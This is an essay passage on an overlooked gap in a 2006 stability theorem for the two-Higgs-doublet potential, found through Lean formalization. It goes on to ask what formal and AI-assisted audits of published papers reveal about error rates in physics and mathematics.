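Maniatis and colleagues compared their results with earlier ones. Their conditions for strong stability reproduce those that Deshpande and Ma found in 1978 for a more symmetric potential. Their method gives the known stability condition and Higgs masses of the MSSM, and their ranking of the stationary points agrees with work by Barroso, Ferreira and Santos. These comparisons are good evidence for the parts they test, but none of them involves a marginal potential, so they would have given the same results whether or not condition C was sufficient.

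Numerical work was no more likely to expose the problem. *2HDMC* writes the lengths of the doublets as r cos γ and r sin γ, drops the common factor r⁴, and requires the remaining quartic expression to be positive for all angles. The minimum of this expression is zero for the counterexample, so the test rejects the potential. The user would see another rejected set of parameters, with no sign that the potential is marginally stable according to a theorem.

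A program that sampled the full potential, including its quadratic terms, could easily have accepted the counterexample as stable. At K₀ = 100, V is negative for about 1% of the directions on the surface of the ball. At K₀ = 1,000,000, it is negative for only about one direction in 45,000, although its lowest value drops from about −16 to about −7,500. Sampling at larger fields therefore makes the instability harder to find, even though it seems like a more thorough test.

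Physicists find mistakes in stability conditions when the mistakes affect more of the parameter space. *Theoretical constraints on beyond Standard Model extensions of the Higgs potential* reports that some earlier studies used conditions that were too restrictive and excluded acceptable potentials. A scan can reveal that kind of mistake because the conditions exclude points that turn out to be acceptable. But a random scan never samples the potentials that the 2006 error affects.

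There is little direct evidence about how carefully people read the theorem before citing it. Even Tooby-Smith, who was about to check the argument line by line, thought an error unlikely. Someone who needed a stability condition for a study of Higgs decays had even less reason to prove the theorem again. The 2006 text also omits the requirement λ₅ > 0 from the simplified conditions for the first example. Testing one set of numerical values can reveal this omission, which suggests that people did not check the conditions carefully.

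### How Ivanov treated the same problem

Ivanov arrived at the same light cone as the 2006 paper but used it differently. He allowed any invertible linear mixing of the two doublets, including mixings that stretch one relative to the other. Apart from an overall rescaling, these act on K as rotations and boosts act on space and time in relativity. His potential is the same as before, with the quartic part written as

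V₄ = ½ Σ Λ_μν K_μ K_ν,

where μ and ν run from 0 to 3.

In the 2006 paper, Ivanov takes "bounded from below" to mean that V₄ is positive for every allowed K other than zero. This is the strong case, so the marginal case never arises. This definition is too strict, since it excludes the MSSM, but every potential that satisfies it is bounded from below. Ivanov also lists degenerate situations as a subject for later work.

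Ivanov (2007), the sequel, relaxed the requirement a year later. He allows V₄ to be zero in some directions, but calls this viable "only when the mass term" grows along them. This is the weak case, and he does not claim that J₂ ≥ 0 would be enough. *Properties of the general NHDM. II. Higgs potential and its symmetries* again requires a strictly positive quartic part for the families of potentials it studies.

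So these papers avoided the error by asking for more than a lower bound requires. They do not show that anyone had seen the problem. In fact, Ivanov's method makes it particularly hard to see. He proves that a strictly positive V₄ can always be brought to the diagonal form

V₄ = ½(Λ₀K₀² − Λ₁K₁² − Λ₂K₂² − Λ₃K₃²)

by a suitable mixing of the doublets. In this form η₁, η₂ and η₃ are zero, so condition C is sufficient for stability, as in the symmetric models discussed earlier. The mixing itself turns rays into rays and changes neither condition C nor the existence of a lower bound. The 2006 theorem is therefore correct for every potential whose quartic part can be made diagonal in this way.

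The counterexample has V₄ = (K₀ − K₁)², and no mixing makes it diagonal. A rotation or boost turns K₀ − K₁ into another combination that contains K₀ together with at least one of K₁, K₂ and K₃, so its square always has a cross term. When Ivanov relaxed his requirement, he listed two new possibilities, Λ₀ = 0 and Λ₀ equal to one of the other three. Both assume that V₄ is diagonal, so the list omits the kind of potential for which the theorem fails. (This argument is not in Ivanov's papers, and Lean has not checked it.)

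A reader comparing the two papers would have seen that one requires J₂ > 0 where J₄ is zero, while the other allows J₂ = 0. But the stricter condition looks like ordinary caution, and to work out whether it is necessary, the reader would have had to look at nearby directions, where J₄ is small but not zero.

Some evidence suggests that nobody compared the papers closely at this point, or at least that the preprint doesn't reflect any comparison. For the MSSM, the usual example of a potential with J₄ = 0 in some directions, Ivanov gives Λ₀ = 0 and negative values for the other three. The parameters in the 2006 paper give Λ₀ = Λ₁ = Λ₂ = g²/4 and Λ₃ = −g′²/4. These four values are basis-independent, so the two papers contradict each other.

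The 2006 values are correct. The MSSM's doublets have opposite hypercharge, so one has to be conjugated before the general formulas apply. Maniatis and colleagues do this explicitly. Omitting this step gives Λ₀ = 0 and weakens the stability condition from the correct ξ₀ > |m₃²| to ξ₀ > 0. The slip concerns only an illustration and does not affect Ivanov's general results.

### Would a stricter referee have been enough?

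A referee could have asked Maniatis and colleagues to write out the proof that condition C is sufficient, which doesn't require a computer. They would presumably have proved the strong and weak cases in a few lines, as they do in the corrected text, and then got stuck on the marginal one.

Ivanov's first paper gives a full proof of the statement about diagonal form, whereas the 2006 paper gave readers only half a sentence to check. In a footnote, Ivanov thanks Celso Nishi for finding a flaw in an earlier version of his proof. He repaired it, and the statement stands. This is only one example, but it shows that colleagues in this field did check proofs closely enough to find mistakes when the proofs were written out.

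The objection is therefore right that Lean was not necessary for finding this error, but stricter refereeing might still have missed it in practice. Referees have limited time and must choose which sentences to doubt, and the erroneous one looked like a restatement of something obvious. Requiring a proof in both directions for every "necessary and sufficient" claim would have helped, and it would take much less work than formalization. But the 2006 text gives a reason for both directions, so a referee applying this rule would still have had to notice that the reason was inadequate.

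In Lean, sufficiency is a separate statement, and nobody can use it as a proved result until it has a proof. This holds however obvious the statement seems, and whether the obstacle is a missing bound or a wrong sign. (According to the Xena Project, three of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.) The order of work also helped, because Tooby-Smith had to deal with condition C before he could start on the recipe. He therefore reached the gap before any of the algebra that might have distracted a referee.

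For most of the twenty years, formalizing the 2006 paper was not realistic. Before Mathlib and Physlib, whose first paper dates from 2024, anyone attempting it would have had to build much of the groundwork first.

Formalization can also miss gaps that a good referee would catch. As Bastounis and colleagues warn, a Lean proof of a theorem does not show that the written argument for it is correct. In the 2006 paper, the arguments for the strong and weak cases also treat each ray separately, so they have the same gap as the argument for the marginal case, but their conclusions are true. Someone formalizing only those two cases could have supplied the missing compactness argument, obtained a proof that checks in Lean, and never noticed that the printed reasoning was incomplete. The gap came to light in the marginal case because the conclusion there is false, so no other argument could fill it.

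## Judging how common such errors are

As far as Tooby-Smith knows, nobody had previously found a non-trivial error in a research-level physics paper by formalizing it. The 2006 paper was one of the first such papers that anyone had tried to formalize, and it contained an error. He writes that one could make the "worrying extrapolation" that the physics literature contains many such errors, and he sees this as a reason to make formal verification the gold standard for physics papers.

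### Earlier errors found by formalization

Tooby-Smith's example of a smaller find comes from quantum information theory. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati, 2025) formalizes a theorem about telling quantum states apart. An experimenter has many copies of a system and wants to know whether they are all in a state ρ or in some state from a given set, such as the unentangled ones. The theorem gives the rate at which the chance of wrongly choosing ρ falls as the number of copies grows, while the chance of the opposite mistake stays below a fixed level.

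The first proof, from 2010, had a gap, but researchers noticed it in 2023 without this formalization. Meiburg and colleagues formalized a later proof, by Hayashi and Yamasaki, and found two steps that can fail when a quantity is infinite. One subtracts two relative entropies (a measure of how different two states are) as if both were finite, although either can be infinite and ∞ − ∞ is undefined. The other starts from any sequence of states and repeatedly shrinks a gap between two quantities by a fixed factor, which fails if the gap is infinite at the start. The team rewrote the first step to use only addition, and proved for the second that a suitable starting sequence exists. The theorem still held, although in October 2025 the Lean proof still assumed a few standard facts without proving them. *Lean-Quantum* (2026) cites a proof of a stronger version.

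*Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) provides a milder case. It formalizes the adsorption theories of Langmuir and of Brunauer, Emmett and Teller (BET), which describe how gas molecules stick to a surface. Lean required conditions that the original derivations had left unstated. BET theory, for instance, sums a geometric series over infinitely many layers of molecules, and the sum is finite only if the ratio x of successive terms is below 1. Since x is the gas pressure divided by the pressure at which the gas condenses, the condition holds wherever anyone would use the theory. Adding it completes the derivation without changing the result.

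In 2024, during work towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found a faulty lemma in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby. The paper is a standard reference on divided powers, which stand in for expressions like xⁿ/n! where division by n! is impossible. A large theory called crystalline cohomology depends on divided powers, so the error left it in doubt until experts found another argument in the literature.

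In all of these cases the final result was true. In a case from 2019, which Tooby-Smith does not mention, the published claim was itself false. In a well-known 1999 letter, *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies*, Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein claimed that one move in a quantum version of the prisoner's dilemma, the "miracle move", guarantees a player at least 3 points against an opponent restricted to classical moves. Anthony Bordg and Yijun He, who were formalizing the game in Isabelle, showed that it does not. If the opponent's move is a rotation by an angle θ, where 0 means cooperating and π means defecting, the quantum player's expected score is 3 − 2 sin θ, which is 3 at θ = 0 and θ = π but only 1 at θ = π/2.

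This is a substantive error in a physics paper, published more than six years before the one in the 2HDM. The letter's central result, an equilibrium in which both players use quantum moves, does not depend on it. The priority claim is therefore too broad as worded, though the 2006 theorem may well be the first main theorem of a physics paper to be found invalid through formalization.

No second theorem of that kind is known to have been found invalid since March 2026, but this is weak evidence that no others exist. Castillo-Ramirez (2026) observes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that journals in his own field rarely publish corrections, and that many mistakes experts know about never get written down.

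### Estimating a rate from one failure

Estimating an error rate from this one failure requires knowing how many research papers people had formalized by then, and Tooby-Smith gives no count. The number was probably very small, because in October 2025 Meiburg and colleagues still described checking a recent result, rather than textbook theorems, as their most dramatic departure from earlier work in physics.

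Suppose, as an illustration, that the number was five and the papers were a random sample. A 95% confidence interval leaves out every failure rate p at which the observed result would be a surprise. Its lower end solves

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.025,

which is the rate at which five papers would contain any failure at all only one time in forty. Its upper end solves

(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ = 0.025,

where seeing no more than one failure would be equally rare. The solutions are about 0.5% and 72%. If the number was ten, again as an illustration, the interval runs from about 0.25% to 45%. Narrowing it takes many more papers: six failures in a random sample of a hundred would give roughly 2% to 13%.

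The real papers were not a random sample, and their selection could bias an estimate of the error rate in either direction. Tooby-Smith chose the 2006 paper because he thought it likely to be correct, which suggests that the rate elsewhere is higher. But people are asking about the rate because he found an error, and they would not have extrapolated from a correct theorem, so the estimate could also be too high. The papers were also unusually mathematical, so they don't represent papers that rest on simulations or measurements.

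I would not put weight on any single figure from this range, or even on its lower end.

There may still be many such errors, since a rate of 0.5% would mean about fifty in every ten thousand papers.

The error rate also depends on what counts as a failure. If a paper fails whenever a printed step does not work as written, then Hayashi and Yamasaki's proof failed too, and most papers might. Far fewer will fail if only a false main result counts. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing papers with their authors' help, shows how much the two standards can differ. On one of the developers' own papers, about neural causal models, the system proved 20 of the 29 results and refuted two beyond repair, neither of them a main result. On another, about optimal transport, it proved all twelve results as printed.

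Larger samples are available in mathematics. Tim Gehrunger's post *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) summarizes a study in which he and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. A further step verified each counterexample and graded its severity.

| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
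|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |

The error in the 2006 theorem would be hard to classify in this table, because the theorem was the paper's central claim but one added condition repairs it. The comparable share of the earlier papers is 6% if the error counts as major and 36% if it counts as minor.

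The 1.5% in the last column is only two papers, but the earlier rate would have given about eight. Gehrunger thinks this is probably because some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix the errors it finds. He adds that part of the drop may be due to models finding it harder to spot errors in arguments that AI helped to write. If the first explanation is right, older papers are more worrying because they had no such check. The method also misses true theorems with invalid proofs, and false theorems when the model fails to find a counterexample.

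### Audits of published papers by AI

In December 2026 Google DeepMind released *Formal Papers*, a far larger collection of mathematics and computer science research that AI has translated into Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* cites an outside count of 27,939 papers on 5 December. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) that 1,109 of the records are marked as having a key result that the AI refuted.

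That is about 4% of the papers, close to the 6% in Gehrunger's study, but it is not an error rate because a refutation may concern a statement that the paper never made. Lean has checked the proofs, but Google DeepMind describes the match between the Lean statements and the papers as experimental and in need of human verification. 新智元 also found records labelled as reviewed by an AI agent, with the paper's authors not yet contacted.

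Some of the proofs are also weaker because they rely on known theorems that Lean's libraries lack. The project adds each of these as an axiom, which it calls a "megatheorem". If the AI has stated one slightly too strongly, the axiom may be false, and a refutation that uses it does not show that the paper is wrong. Radar Digital explains that the project records which papers depend on which megatheorems, so a reader can find the axioms to check.

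Smaller collections suggest that refuted statements are often mistranslations. *Maestro* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing Lean proofs, reports that the system refuted 22 statements in standard test sets. Most were faulty translations of sound mathematics. One was already wrong in the research paper it came from, and the maintainers of its test set later removed it.

An audit of astrophysics papers that did not use Lean drew more attention and fared worse. In November 2026 a post on X reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers, after about 150,000 papers were indexed and 50,000 audited. According to Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, the audit screened the 50,000 for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, of which 200 were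 the most cited and 459 were added later. That is about 1.3 major errors per paper.

Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the chemical composition of galaxies depends on their mass. According to the AI, the paper's simulations agreed with observations only if one mixed different calibrations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so he did not consider it an error. The AI's proposed correction relied on a single calibration, a practice that the field generally avoids. Torrey had no obvious reason to be lenient, since he co-wrote one of the papers that the audit cited against this one.

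Durrett concludes that many of the 872 claims are the AI's mistakes. The evidence is a few claims picked because an expert knew the papers, which is too small and selective a sample to estimate what fraction are mistaken. But it is enough to show that 872 can't be used as a count of errors.

AI reviewers can do much better than this. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 possible mistakes that a checker based on GPT-5 had flagged in published AI papers, and confirmed 83.2% of them. Castillo-Ramirez ran a few dozen mathematics papers through AI and found that all five errors it flagged were real. Neither result shows how many errors the AI overlooked. Several independent AI reviews did miss gaps in the arguments of a mathematics paper, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). An attempt to formalize the paper in Lean exposed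 the gaps within a day or so, and AI then repaired them.

### Why a counterexample is stronger evidence than a flagged passage

When an AI flags a passage, someone still has to decide what the passage means, what standard of evidence the field expects, and whether the objection is sound. In the galaxy example this took a specialist, and another might have judged the word "match" more harshly. A counterexample leaves much less to decide. Castillo-Ramirez says he can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2 if someone shows him why, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

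Tooby-Smith's potential has this advantage even without Lean. It doesn't matter who found the potential or how, and the arithmetic requires no expertise in Higgs physics.

A formal counterexample can mislead if the statement it refutes differs from the one in the paper. For example, the system in *Maestro* refuted a Lean version of a competition problem that asks for a proof that f(1/2) is irrational, where f is a power series. The Lean version had `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. The series diverges at 1, and Mathlib gives a divergent sum the value 0, which is rational. The refutation was valid for the Lean statement but had no bearing on the original problem.

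Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of ordinary mathematical prose, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. People therefore have to compare each formal statement with the original, which is feasible for one theorem with short definitions. The four physicists who wrote the 2HDM theorem in effect did this when they corrected it. The 1,109 marked records in *Formal Papers* would each need the same comparison.

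### Physics results that are not theorems

All of these methods require a statement precise enough to refute, and much of physics does not provide one. Douglas (2026) observes in *Axioms for physical reasoning* that most results in theoretical physics are not theorems. Physicists trust them because the arguments are coherent, independent calculations agree and, ultimately, the results account for experiments. Papers of this kind contain no proof to check, so it makes little sense to ask how many would pass formalization.

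Douglas's example is the Seiberg–Witten solution, which describes the exact low-energy behaviour of a supersymmetric gauge theory through the geometry of a family of curves. A rigorous derivation would first require constructing the interacting theory mathematically, a task on the scale of the Yang–Mills Millennium Prize Problem. Douglas instead writes the physical assumptions down as eight named postulates. One is that the low-energy description breaks down only where a charged particle becomes massless. He then uses the postulates and some classical mathematics to prove in Lean that, for the simplest gauge group, SU(2), a solution exists and is unique up to duality.

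Lean then checks the derivation of the solution from the postulates. It does not check the postulates themselves, which Douglas tests by outside review and an independent numerical calculation. He states these physical postulates as hypotheses in each theorem, whereas mathematical facts that nobody has yet proved in Lean enter as axioms, which the command `#print axioms` lists. To see everything a result assumes, a reader has to look at both the hypotheses and the axioms.

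This would have been only a partial defence against the 2006 error. If someone had entered the sufficiency of condition C as an axiom, Lean would have accepted everything that followed from it. But the claim would have appeared by name on a short list, instead of in half a sentence between two correct arguments, and a sceptical reader might have tried to prove it.

Formalizations can also contain assumptions that aren't labelled as assumptions. *AxQM* (2026), a test set for proofs in quantum mechanics, describes formalizations that state the conclusion as a definition, or that take the conclusion or a critical step as a hypothesis. Physics is more prone to this than mathematics, because physics texts often use the same words for a physical object and for the mathematical object that models it. Confusion between the two is unlikely for the 2HDM potential.

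The choice of definition can matter more than the proof. *Formalization of QFT* (2026) presents a Lean proof that a free scalar field, the simplest quantum field, satisfies a standard list of axioms. In his blog post *Formalization of QFT?*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit replies that physicists have no accepted definition of a quantum field theory. The project uses a definition from a textbook by Glimm and Jaffe, which treats a theory as a probability measure with five properties. By Woit's account, most of the work went into fitting the free field to this definition, which does not cover the gauge fields and fermions of fundamental physics. Erhard Seiler, who has worked on such axioms for decades, agrees in a comment that there is no physical motivation for requiring a probability measure.

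Woit also objects that nobody doubted the proof. Tooby-Smith had no doubts about the 2006 theorem either, so confidence alone is a poor reason not to check. But specialists have worked through the construction of the free field for half a century, whereas nobody had written a proof of the step that failed in 2006. Woit's objection to the definition is more serious, because a proof assistant cannot settle it. A correct formalization shows that the free field meets the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, but not whether those are the right axioms for the theories that describe known particles.
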